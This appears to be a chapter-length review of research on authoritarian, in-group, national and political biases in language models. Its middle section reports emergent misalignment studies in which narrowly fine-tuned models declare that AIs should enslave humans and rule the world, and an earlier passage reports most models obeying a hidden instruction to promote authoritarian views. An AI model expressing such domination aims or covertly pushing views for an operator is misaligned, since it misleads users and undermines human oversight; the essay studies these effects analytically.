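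In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) gave eight chat models the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire that measures authoritarian attitudes. The models rated 30 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), three times in English and three times in Mandarin. The midpoint is 3.5, and people who took the test in the 1950s averaged about 3.84.

In English, every model averaged below the midpoint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score, 1.89, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.79. All eight scored higher in Mandarin, although the difference was statistically significant for only four. Llama rose to 3.86 and was the only model to cross the midpoint. That made it about as authoritarian, by this measure, as the average person who took the test in the 1950s.

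The ratings of individual statements were less uniform.

| Statement, shortened | Llama, English | Llama, Mandarin | Claude, English | Claude, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than laws, the country needs a few devoted leaders | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Young people most need strict discipline | 4.67 | 5.00 | 2.67 | 4.00 |
| An insult to our honour should always be punished | 1.33 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 2.00 |

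In English, Llama agreed with the statement about leaders, and it gave the same rating in Mandarin. Its English average was low even though it showed some agreement with authoritarian ideas.

Missing attachments don't easily explain the shift between languages, since a model has no relatives whichever language it is using. The training text in each language is a more likely cause. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that Mandarin prompts moved all 11 models it tested towards pro-China positions, about seven times as far on average as Portuguese prompts did. The effect in that study therefore came mostly from using Mandarin, rather than from using any language other than English. However, supporting China is not the same as agreeing with authoritarian statements, and a translated statement may also sound milder or more ordinary than the original.

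The questionnaire also has weaknesses. In the original F-scale, agreement always counts as authoritarian, so a model that agreed more readily with any statement in Mandarin would score higher in that language. Many of the statements concern obedience and discipline, which someone can value without ranking groups or individuals by worth.

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used a wider set of tests on 17 models: 15 questionnaires, 120 short scenarios and 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political issues. All the models gave a substantial share of authoritarian answers on the questionnaires. When they could answer freely, the estimated share was about 21% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 52% for Grok 4.1 Fast, with wide margins of error. On the realistic tasks, no final model's share exceeded 7.7%.

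Models' rates on multiple-choice questionnaires had almost no correlation with their rates on realistic tasks (0.01). Their open-ended answers to the same statements correlated better with the task rates (0.65), but so few models were tested that the true correlation could be close to zero. The F-scale results therefore show which statements models will endorse, but are weak evidence of what they write for users.

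Einwiller and colleagues also gave 17 models a hidden instruction to promote authoritarian views. Fifteen complied to some extent, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT 5 were robust. Most of these models can evidently argue for hierarchy when an operator instructs them to, whatever their default answers.

### From insecure code to AI rule

A model can also start to favour hierarchy without being asked to. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, which means they trained it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The examples were 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for code and the reply contained a security flaw, with no comment or warning.

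The new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers expected. They didn't expect its answers on other subjects to change, but it also praised Nazi ideology and gave users dangerous advice. When a user asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it replied that AIs are inherently superior, should enslave humans and "should rule the world". Betley and colleagues call this spread of harmful behaviour emergent misalignment.

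To measure misalignment, the researchers sampled many answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o then rated how harmful each answer was. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned instead, the rate rose to about 50%.

However, the researchers had selected these eight questions. On a broader set of 48 that they had fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate was only 6%, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. All these rates also include harmful answers unrelated to rank, such as advice to hire a hitman.

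The control experiments count against the interpretation that fine-tuning exposes what the model was like all along beneath a polite surface. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause the broad change, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless reason, such as teaching. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but didn't show the same broad change.

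Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had no assistant training. It often gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. If domination were the base model's natural preference, the version trained on secure code should have shown it too. The comparison is imperfect because the base model answered everything in code and the researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task.

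Nadaf describes two other explanations. The first is that training on sabotaged code makes the model treat its own replies as the work of a malicious author, and it then answers other questions as such an author would. The second is that training changes whatever parameters help with the narrow task, and some of these also affect other behaviour. The broad change is then a by-product and involves no inference about an author.

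Evidence for the malicious author comes from the models' internal activity. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the answers to the eight questions were then misaligned. The researchers found that some of the internal patterns of activity that had become stronger respond to sarcasm, manipulation or requests for an "evil" assistant.

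Vetter and colleagues then strengthened single patterns in models that had not received harmful training. Strengthening one pattern raised a Gemma model's misalignment rate to 62%. Strengthening another produced the declaration "One world, one people, all worshipping me". Randomly chosen patterns had almost no effect. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the influential patterns, they found many stories about villains and domination.

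Nadaf tested the idea in a different way on one Qwen model. He had it process the same replies twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking this difference during harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4%. Something like a reckless character was therefore available before the harmful fine-tuning, though Nadaf's method can't show whether it came from pretraining or later training.

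Other results fit the simple version of this story less well. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on the villain stories themselves did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had generated from the same material did. In Nadaf's coding experiment, the code with a teaching purpose produced at least as many misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) as the plain insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%). The contrast that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o therefore didn't reappear in his smaller model.

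The model may also be doing more than playing a part. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that training a model to speak as a character usually changed its style but had little effect on which statements it internally represented as true. But emergent misalignment changed these representations well beyond the harmful subject of the training. The shift also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could partly predict how aligned the model's later answers would be from its internal activity before the narrow training.

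On balance, the experiments suggest that models have learned many characters from text, including tyrants, and that training on a few thousand examples can make a model much more likely to respond as one of them. This is evidence that a model without kin or tribe can come to favour hierarchy, but because the effect depends on harmful examples, it is poor evidence that such a model naturally tends to do so.

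The answers also have little in common with the impartial arguments for rank. Plato, for example, argued that authority should go to those with the skill to rule, just as a trained navigator should steer a ship. "AIs are inherently superior to humans" ranks the speaker's own group above another without mentioning skill.

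## Do language models really have no group attachments?

A language model could behave as if it had a group to favour, even though it has no family or nationality. If models reliably favour a country, a company or other AI systems, the argument that relies on their having no group attachments rests on a false premise.

Psychologists call the group a person belongs to the in-group and everyone else the out-group. People form in-groups very easily. In "minimal-group" experiments, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel began publishing in 1970, people learn that they belong to a group defined by something trivial, such as preferring Klee's paintings to Kandinsky's, and then divide rewards between strangers. They tend to give more to members of their own group.

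A model that favours a group may be imitating people, who write warmly about whatever group they belong to. Or training may have given the model an attachment of its own, a preference for a particular group that persists when the prompt changes.

### "We are" and "They are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models each write 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The study first appeared as a preprint in October 2023, so most of the models are now old.

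In the 56 models that could simply continue a sentence from its opening words, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are" than after "We are". Of these models, 52 showed favouritism towards "we" and 50 showed hostility towards "they".

The researchers then took human sentences with the same openings from web text of the kind used in pretraining. For these, the figures were 68% and 70%. On each measure, most models were statistically indistinguishable from the human average, as one would expect if they had learned the pattern from such text.

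The pattern became much stronger when Hu and colleagues fine-tuned several small models on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. The two figures rose from 86% and 83% to 361% and 550%. One model wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America" after training on Republican tweets, and "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters" after training on Democratic ones. When the researchers removed both the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the tweets, the bias fell to about its original level or lower.

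These results support the view that language models imitate group attachments. The model had no party before the fine-tuning and took on whichever party's tweets it was trained on. A base model that continues "We are" with "a group of talented young people" isn't describing a group of its own either. *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary on the study, also attributes the bias to what models absorb from human writing.

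Models that had been through preference training tended to score lower on both measures than their base versions, although Hu and colleagues had to prompt the two kinds of model differently. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) found the same kind of asymmetry in Chinese-language models. Instruction tuning often reduced the difference in sentiment between "us" and "them", but differences in toxic language were more persistent.

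### Kappas and Tilons

A model can write a sentence about "us" without consequences for itself or anyone else. *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) examined how models treat each other. Each simulation had 20 agents, all running on the same model, and lasted 500 turns. In each turn, one agent chose how to treat another, for example by complimenting it, cooperating with it or criticising it. These actions changed the agents' trust scores, which ran from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5.

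Lee divided the agents into two groups with meaningless names, Kappa and Tilon. Agents couldn't see which group the others belonged to in the first condition, but could in the second and third. In the third, they could also use the most valuable friendly actions only twice in every ten of their own turns. Lee ran each condition 20 times for each of six chat models.

The table shows how much more the agents trusted their own group than the other at the end. The last column gives the average change from hidden to visible labels divided by its standard deviation across the 20 matched runs (Cohen's d).

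| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Visible, with scarcity | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −0.003 | +0.100 | +0.062 | 4.52 |
| Falcon 3 | −0.002 | +0.046 | +0.043 | 2.42 |
| Mistral NeMo | −0.003 | +0.038 | +0.013 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3.1 | −0.002 | +0.033 | +0.009 | 2.41 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.006 | +0.033 | +0.031 | 2.98 |
| OLMo 2 | −0.005 | +0.014 | 0.000 | 0.84 |

The trust gaps are modest, despite the very large values of d. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large, but that benchmark doesn't apply here because pairing the runs removes much of the random variation, so even a small change can produce a large d. The gaps also depend on the rules of the simulation, in which every friendly act raised trust on both sides and the agents saw their current trust scores before acting again.

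When the labels were visible, the agents directed more of their friendly actions towards their own group. Llama's share of compliments, for example, was about 12 percentage points higher when the other agent belonged to the same group. But none of the models criticised or gossiped more than they did without visible labels.

Scarcity did not increase the bias in any model, although a long-standing theory in social psychology predicts that competition for resources makes groups more hostile. This may be because the limit left agents with fewer valuable actions to distribute unequally. The result also fits a larger experiment in which favouritism based only on a group label shrank when being generous meant giving something up.

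Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, had agents divide ten points between a member of their own group and a member of the other group. In one version the agent could keep nothing for itself, and in the other it could keep as many points as it liked. When GPT-4.1 mini could keep nothing and knew only the group labels, the labels shifted its split by 6.2 points towards its own group. When it could keep points, the effect fell to 1.8. Across the 12 OpenAI models with the strongest reactions to a free choice, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2.

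Part of the original effect came from one sentence in the prompt, which said that the agent would receive nothing either way. When Chen deleted it, the share of splits that gave all ten points to one side fell from more than half to a quarter. If a model has to divide points for no reason, and the prompt gives only the group memberships, it may treat the labels as a hint about the task's purpose.

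Not every model reacts to labels. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, all released in 2026, almost always divided the points equally unless Chen gave them a history of other agents' behaviour. Lee's models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so his results may not apply to leading models.

### The developer's country

Kappa and Tilon mean nothing outside the experiment. A model could more plausibly be attached to a country, because developers have nationalities, laws to follow and customers at home. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of seven models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. The models judged disputes between 28 pairs of countries in English, French and Chinese.

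In a typical scenario, an aircraft from one country enters the airspace of another, which shoots it down. The model has to pick the country that acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, the one that acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names. They based the main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the model usually picked different countries for the two questions, as it should if it has a real preference.

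They report preferences as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model picks a country. A score of 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in the country's favour, and +2.91 means about 18 to 1. The table shows how far the Chinese companies' models favoured China when prompted in English.

| Model | Company | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
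| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

All three Western models moved away from China in post-training, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models, all but Yi, therefore shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region. But if each shift were a coin toss, a split at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032), though Qwen's very large shift contributes a lot to that result. Qwen is also the only model that ended up clearly favouring China.

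Qwen's preference for China doesn't depend only on facts about the country. When Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen's favourite was "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and its least favourite was "Bretherland", which sounds English. The chat version of Mistral, a French model, put Bretherland first and rated Zhaodong well below neutral.

Other results weaken the case that Qwen is patriotic. Instructing it to be as neutral as possible cut its preference for China by more than half on one question and by about a third on the other. When it had to give one or two sentences of reasoning before answering, it still assigned a somewhat higher probability to China, but its final choices were almost evenly divided. Mistral's preference for France also depended on the language. It judged France unfavourably in English (−1.46) and favourably in French (+0.45). The English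 figure is unreliable, however, because Mistral gave so little probability to either permitted answer.

Bladon and Bent conclude that the bias originates in post-training, but they concede that post-training might instead make an existing bias detectable with a multiple-choice test. Even if post-training does create the bias, the developer may not have intended it, because it could come from example conversations written mainly by people in one country.

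A second experiment makes loyalty to the developer's country look less likely. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to score two technical proposals, one for a shared digital customs platform and one for a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. The versions of each proposal differed only in which foreign power supported it. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

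| Model | US support | EU support | Chinese support | Russian support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek, score only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, with a justification | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

None of the three American models clearly showed the preference for American over European support that we would expect if they were loyal to the United States. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, showed no preference for China when it gave only a score. When it had to justify the score, it rated policies with Chinese support about 13 points lower than those with American support.

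The justifications often linked Chinese and Russian support to surveillance or ulterior motives, and Western support to credibility. This could be a bias that models learned from Western writing. It could also be a judgement about risk, since whether other countries can trust a shared cyber-security system may depend partly on who supports it. Chupilkin used only ten runs for each combination of policy and supporter, so small differences in the table mean little, but the penalties for China and Russia are too large to dismiss.

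### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed evidence that models favour some nationalities concerns how they value human lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models many pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. One outcome might save some number of people in Nigeria from a terminal illness, and the other a different number in the United States.

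From these choices, the researchers estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that represents how much the model prefers it. Each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ², and

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are equal, the probability is 50%. They then described how utility grows with the number of lives saved, N, by fitting a curve for each country:

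U(N) = a ln(N) + b.

The "exchange rate" is the ratio of lives at which two countries' curves give the same utility. If both curves have the same slope a, one life in the first country is worth

e^((b₁ − b₂) / a)

lives in the second. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Nigerian life about as much as 20 American lives. Pakistan, India, Brazil and China came next after Nigeria, followed by Japan and several European countries, with the United States last.

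GPT-4o's preference for a Nigerian's life over an American's is the opposite of what we would expect if the model were loyal to its developer's country, since an American company made it. The preference isn't impartial either, because an impartial mind wouldn't value a Nigerian's life more than an American's for its own sake.

The formula can also turn a slight preference into a large exchange rate. Suppose that b₁ − b₂ is 0.3 and both variances are 1. Given a choice between saving one person in the first country and one in the second, the model would pick the first country only 58% of the time. If a is 1, the exchange rate is about 1.35. But if the number of lives barely affects the model's choices, so that a is 0.1, the rate is about 20. A rate of 20 to 1 could therefore mean that nationality strongly affects the model's choices, or that it affects them slightly and the number of lives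 hardly matters.

The questions cause further problems. A model that values two lives equally still has to pick one, and if it always breaks the tie the same way, the method records a strong preference. The model may also assume that a Nigerian patient has less access to other treatment. And it may interpret a prompt about which state of the world is preferable as asking which news is better, rather than whom to rescue.

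The main reply is that the choices aren't random. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent, with fewer cases of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Later informal replications extended the method to race, sex and immigration status, and most of the newer models again produced unequal rates. DeepSeek V3.1's rates resembled GPT-5's, while those of xAI's Grok 4 Fast were the closest to equal. But consistent choices can also come from a consistent misreading of the question, and replications that use a similar method share the original's weaknesses.

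The studies are fairly good evidence that models can treat groups of people unequally when forced to make choices about lives. The precise ratios deserve little trust, and nobody has shown that a model would apply them if it had to allocate medical care.

### A model's own name

A model might also be attached to itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 a list of positive and negative words, such as "love" and "war", and told each model to put its own name or a competitor's next to each word.

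All three models strongly favoured themselves on the public websites. GPT-4o gave the self-flattering answer for 98% of the words when the competitor was Gemini, and Claude did so for 97% when the competitor was GPT. If the models had no preference, the figure would be about 50%.

When Lehr and colleagues tested GPT-4o through the API, the preference disappeared. Its rate against Gemini was 53%, which wasn't significantly different from chance. This is probably because the website adds a system prompt with the model's name and the API doesn't. When asked which version of Claude it was, GPT-4o answered that it was Claude 2.0.

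When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it favoured GPT over Gemini for 94% of the words, but when they told it that it was Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2%. It also favoured its maker, OpenAI, over Google only when it was told that it was ChatGPT. Models even favoured "Kingo", a language model that doesn't exist, when the prompt gave them that identity.

Lehr and colleagues report that self-preference also affected more practical judgements, such as evaluations of job candidates and proposals for security software. A chatbot that screens applicants could therefore favour someone connected to its maker. But this preference would come from its system prompt, and the same network given a rival's name would favour the rival.

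Something similar happens with groups of AI systems. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models were more likely to go along with a majority from their own group, even when the groups were just called Blue and Green. The increase was largest when the majority was made up of other AIs. But the models didn't discount the views of human majorities, perhaps because preference training teaches them to take people seriously. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the group was the model's own family, such as GPT or Claude. The researchers gave some agents false labels and showed that the drop in cooperation came from the family name in the prompt.

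### Imitation or attachment?

Imitation and acquired attachment lead to different predictions.

| Test | If models imitate | If training created an attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model a new name or group | It favours the new one | It still favours the old one |
| Show it group members who favour outsiders | It favours outsiders too | It still favours its own group |
| Compare models from different makers | They have similar favourites | Each favours its own maker or country |
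| Compare base and chat versions | The base version already shows the bias | The bias appears in post-training |

GPT-4o quickly changed its allegiance from OpenAI to Google, which is consistent with imitation. Chen found that agents changed allegiance between groups too. After the agents had played ten rounds in one group, he wrote a continuation in which they joined another. He then had them divide points between a stranger from each group. The agents favoured the stranger from the new group on 14 of 15 OpenAI models.

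For the second test, Chen replaced the ten rounds with invented histories. In one, each group favoured itself; in another, everyone divided the points equally; and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. He also hid the group labels in the final choice, where the agent could keep some of the ten points for itself. The table shows how many more points the agent gave to its own group than to the other.

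| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone divides equally | Own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +6.4 | +0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +9.0 | +0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

All 15 OpenAI models and all three Claude models favoured the other group when their own group had favoured it in past rounds. Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they have observed. This explains why GPT-6 Astra looked impartial in ordinary games, where every copy of it opened with an equal split and so never saw anything else. The size of these effects is less certain for smaller models, because changing the wording sometimes removed the influence of past rounds.

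Some of Chen's results look more like loyalty. When he offered agents a free move to another group, including a richer one, agents on eight models never accepted, and agents on six others accepted at most 10% of the time. The agents usually said they stayed because their own group had treated them well, which is closer to reciprocity than to love of the group. When the richest other group invited them, 93% of GPT-4o's agents left, but almost none of the agents on several stronger models did.

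Base models already wrote warmly about "us", and post-training usually reduced this warmth, which suggests that the general habit comes from human text. Qwen's preference for China appeared only in the chat version, so it is the best candidate for an attachment that post-training created. But Qwen is only one model, its preference nearly disappeared from its choices when it explained them, and DeepSeek showed no similar preference in Chupilkin's experiment.

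Imitation therefore explains more of the evidence. Like models, people take sides on the basis of trivial labels and copy the norms of their group, but most people also have attachments that a new label wouldn't remove. A woman who changes employers may soon cheer for the new company, but she still cares about her children. None of these experiments found comparable attachments in a model.

The argument from missing attachments assumes that language models have no group attachments, which is roughly right for a model answering an anonymous questionnaire. With no label in the prompt, Lee's agents showed no group bias and GPT-4o didn't favour its own name. But most people use chatbots whose system prompts tell the model who it is and who made it, and giving a model a role can make it more willing to take sides. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused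 to divide rewards between named groups 24% of the time when it had no assigned personality, but only about 2% of the time when it had one.

Even where language models have no group attachments, this doesn't explain impartial behaviour very well. None of the models in Chen's experiment had kin or a country, yet nearly all favoured their own group after seeing others favour theirs. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own side, although it did copy generosity towards the other side. Training is the more likely cause of this difference, as it is for the difference between the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

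## How much comes from the text models are trained on?

In pretraining, a model learns how often each continuation follows a given opening, whether or not the opinion it expresses is right. Suppose that 60% of the authors in the training data who wrote "The minimum wage should be" continued with "raised" and 40% with "abolished". If the model gives "raised" a probability of p, its average penalty on these sentences is

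−0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = 0.6. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to reproduce the split between authors, including the minority.

A modest imbalance in the training text can produce one-sided answers. If "raised" has a 60% probability and "abolished" 40%, a chatbot that always gives its most probable answer will write "raised" every time. "Abolished" becomes more likely if the prompt shows that a business lobby is writing. The balance of the data therefore matters most when the prompt gives few clues about the writer, as when an anonymous user asks a chatbot a question.

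That balance depends partly on who writes online and in which language. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 93% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 was in English, the first language of about 5% of the world's people. The training text contained about 181 billion English words and 190 million Chinese ones. In 2020–21, about 98% of people in Northern Europe had internet access, compared with 29% in Africa.

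The type of text may matter too. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, found that models in the older BERT family gave more socially conservative answers than GPT models. They suggest this is because books made up more of the BERT models' training text, and older books tend to be more conservative than web pages. They didn't test this explanation, and human feedback on the later GPT models could also have contributed.

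Filtering and repetition can then change the political balance of the text without anyone intending it. Suppose a collection has 300 left-leaning pages and 200 right-leaning ones. A quality filter selects 30 of the left-leaning pages and 10 of the right-leaning ones to appear seven times each, while the rest appear once. Counting repeats, the model trains on 480 left-leaning pages and 260 right-leaning ones, so the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning pages rises from 1.5 to about 1.8.

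### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Ceron and colleagues measured the balance of left- and right-leaning text in the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models chosen because their training sets don't overlap. From each pretraining set they drew a random sample of 200,000 documents, or 500,000 for Olmo's main set, leaving out code and mathematics. They removed text that wasn't in English, then had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They did the same for two of Olmo's post-training sets.

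| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3 example conversations | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 preference comparisons | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

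More than 93% of the documents in each set were neutral, which mostly means they weren't about politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set. The post-training sets contained less political text than the pretraining sets, but it was much more lopsided.

The true imbalance may be larger, because on news articles that people had labelled, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. But mistakes on neutral pages could matter more, because there are so many neutral pages. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of Dolma 3's neutral pages as political, those pages would make up about a sixth of all the pages it counted as left-leaning or right-leaning.

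Ceron and colleagues also checked which news outlets the documents came from. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 and right-leaning ones 0.20%, and the gap in RefinedWeb was similar. But their list of popular American outlets included 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, and they counted only documents that the classifier had labelled as left-leaning or right-leaning. The check is therefore stronger evidence for the direction of the imbalance than for its size.

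Left-leaning documents also focused more on minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones focused more on taxes, Christianity, gun laws and policing. A model could therefore have been trained on mostly left-leaning text about housing and mostly right-leaning text about guns.

### Do models take the same positions as their data?

Ceron and colleagues next compared the data with the models' answers on eight policy areas. They had GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, judge whether documents supported or opposed each policy, and calculated

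stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing).

For example, 300 documents in favour of a larger welfare state and 100 against would give a stance of +0.5.

The researchers measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting-advice applications. They put each statement to the models in 72 versions, including paraphrases and negations, and collected 30 answers to each version. The models' answers generally supported welfare, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy, and opposed free-market economics and strict limits on migration. Both the models and most of the datasets showed only a weak stance on law and order.

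The average correlation between the data and the models was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The Olmo base model already had a correlation of 0.92 with its main pretraining set. After Olmo was trained on example conversations, its correlation with those conversations was 0.96. Pythia's correlation was only 0.66 and wasn't statistically significant, probably because the model gave so many invalid answers.

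This suggests that much of the pattern was present before post-training, although Olmo's base model had already trained on some assistant-style text during midtraining. The finding doesn't prove that the data caused the models' positions. Ceron and colleagues call the link "associative rather than causal".

Each correlation is based on only eight policy areas. The stances in the pretraining sets also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon's answers would probably correlate strongly with Olmo's data even though Falcon didn't train on it. A high correlation between a model's answers and its own training data therefore can't show that those particular documents shaped the answers.

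Correlation also ignores the overall level of support. If the data's stances on three left-wing policies are +0.2, 0 and −0.2, and the model's are +0.6, +0.4 and +0.2, the correlation is 1, even though the model is 0.4 points further left than its data on every policy. Something else, such as post-training, could have caused that shift.

### Which parties' texts can models predict best?

Most companies keep their training data secret, so researchers can't count the documents in it. Lerner and Yvon instead used perplexity to measure how well models predict the language of different parties. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of one party's slogan probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Taking −log₂ of each gives 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, an average of 2, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. If the values for another party's slogan are 1, 3, 4 and 4 bits, the average is 3 and the perplexity is 2³ = 8,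 which means the model predicts the second slogan less well.

Lerner and Yvon tested how well ten models, the base and chat versions of five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, predict political texts. The texts came from party programmes, national parliaments and the European Parliament, and covered 37 languages in total. In most languages, some parties' texts were significantly easier to predict than others'.

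The researchers sorted parties into five families to compare them across countries. In each of ten languages, they ranked the families by how well a model predicted their programmes. They measured this in bits per character, which is closely related to perplexity. The best-predicted family received 4 points and the worst 0. If a model favoured no family across languages, each would average 2 points.

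| Party family | Average points, range across the ten models |
|---|---|
| Socialist and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
| Liberal | 1.5–2.0 |
| Conservative | 2.4–3.1 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

The parties to the left of the social democrats did worse than the conservatives. They should have done well if models were simply better at predicting left-wing language. This looks more like a pull towards the large mainstream parties than towards the left, although liberal parties, which are often centrist, also did poorly.

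The same pattern appears within Portugal. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B needed an average of 521 bits to predict a text from a Socialist speech in parliament. It needed 574 for the radical Left Bloc, 592 for the far-right party Chega and 598 for Livre, a small green party on the left.

For the European Parliament, the same model's perplexity was 17.7 for the main centre-left group and 17.8 for the main centre-right one. It was 19.7 for the radical left, 21.0 for the Greens and 21.7 for members outside any group. But it was only 17.9 for Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a Eurosceptic group on the right, so not every group outside the mainstream is hard to predict.

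Lerner and Yvon couldn't inspect the training data, so the cause remains unclear. Mainstream parties may appear in it more often, or they may use language closer to that of newspapers and official documents. The difference can affect users, because the models also tended to translate a party's speeches less well when they predicted its language poorly.

Base and chat versions gave almost the same results. On the European Parliament texts, their perplexities correlated at 0.99, or 0.97 for Gemma. Lerner and Yvon conclude that unequal treatment of parties comes from pretraining and that post-training hardly affects it. This is reasonable for predicting and translating texts, but it doesn't extend to the opinions a chatbot expresses.

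### An American reading of an Australian law

Training text can also move a model to the right. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues used an early base version of GPT-3, before OpenAI had done much to train its models as assistants. They asked it to summarise texts whose values differed from those of most Americans, and checked whether the summaries kept those values.

One text was an Australian gun law from 1996, which makes owning a gun a privilege that depends on public safety. Four of the six summaries kept this idea reasonably well. One warned that the government would eventually take everyone's guns away, which would mean "the end of the right to self-defense". It urged Australians to ask their representatives to oppose the law.

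Other texts changed more often. Half of the 20 summaries of a 2015 speech by Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, weakened or reversed her defence of refugees. In one, the speaker supported limiting immigration. Six of nine summaries of a passage by the French feminist Simone de Beauvoir left out her criticism of men's wish to dominate women, and one turned it into a claim that women are attracted to dangerous men. Documents from the United Nations and UNESCO changed less, perhaps because many countries had negotiated the wording.

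Johnson and colleagues attribute these changes to the American values in GPT-3's training text. They chose texts likely to produce a conflict, and they present the results as illustrations rather than statistics. They did not compare GPT-3 with a model trained on different text. GPT-3 may have misread de Beauvoir because it failed to detect her irony, rather than because of an American bias.

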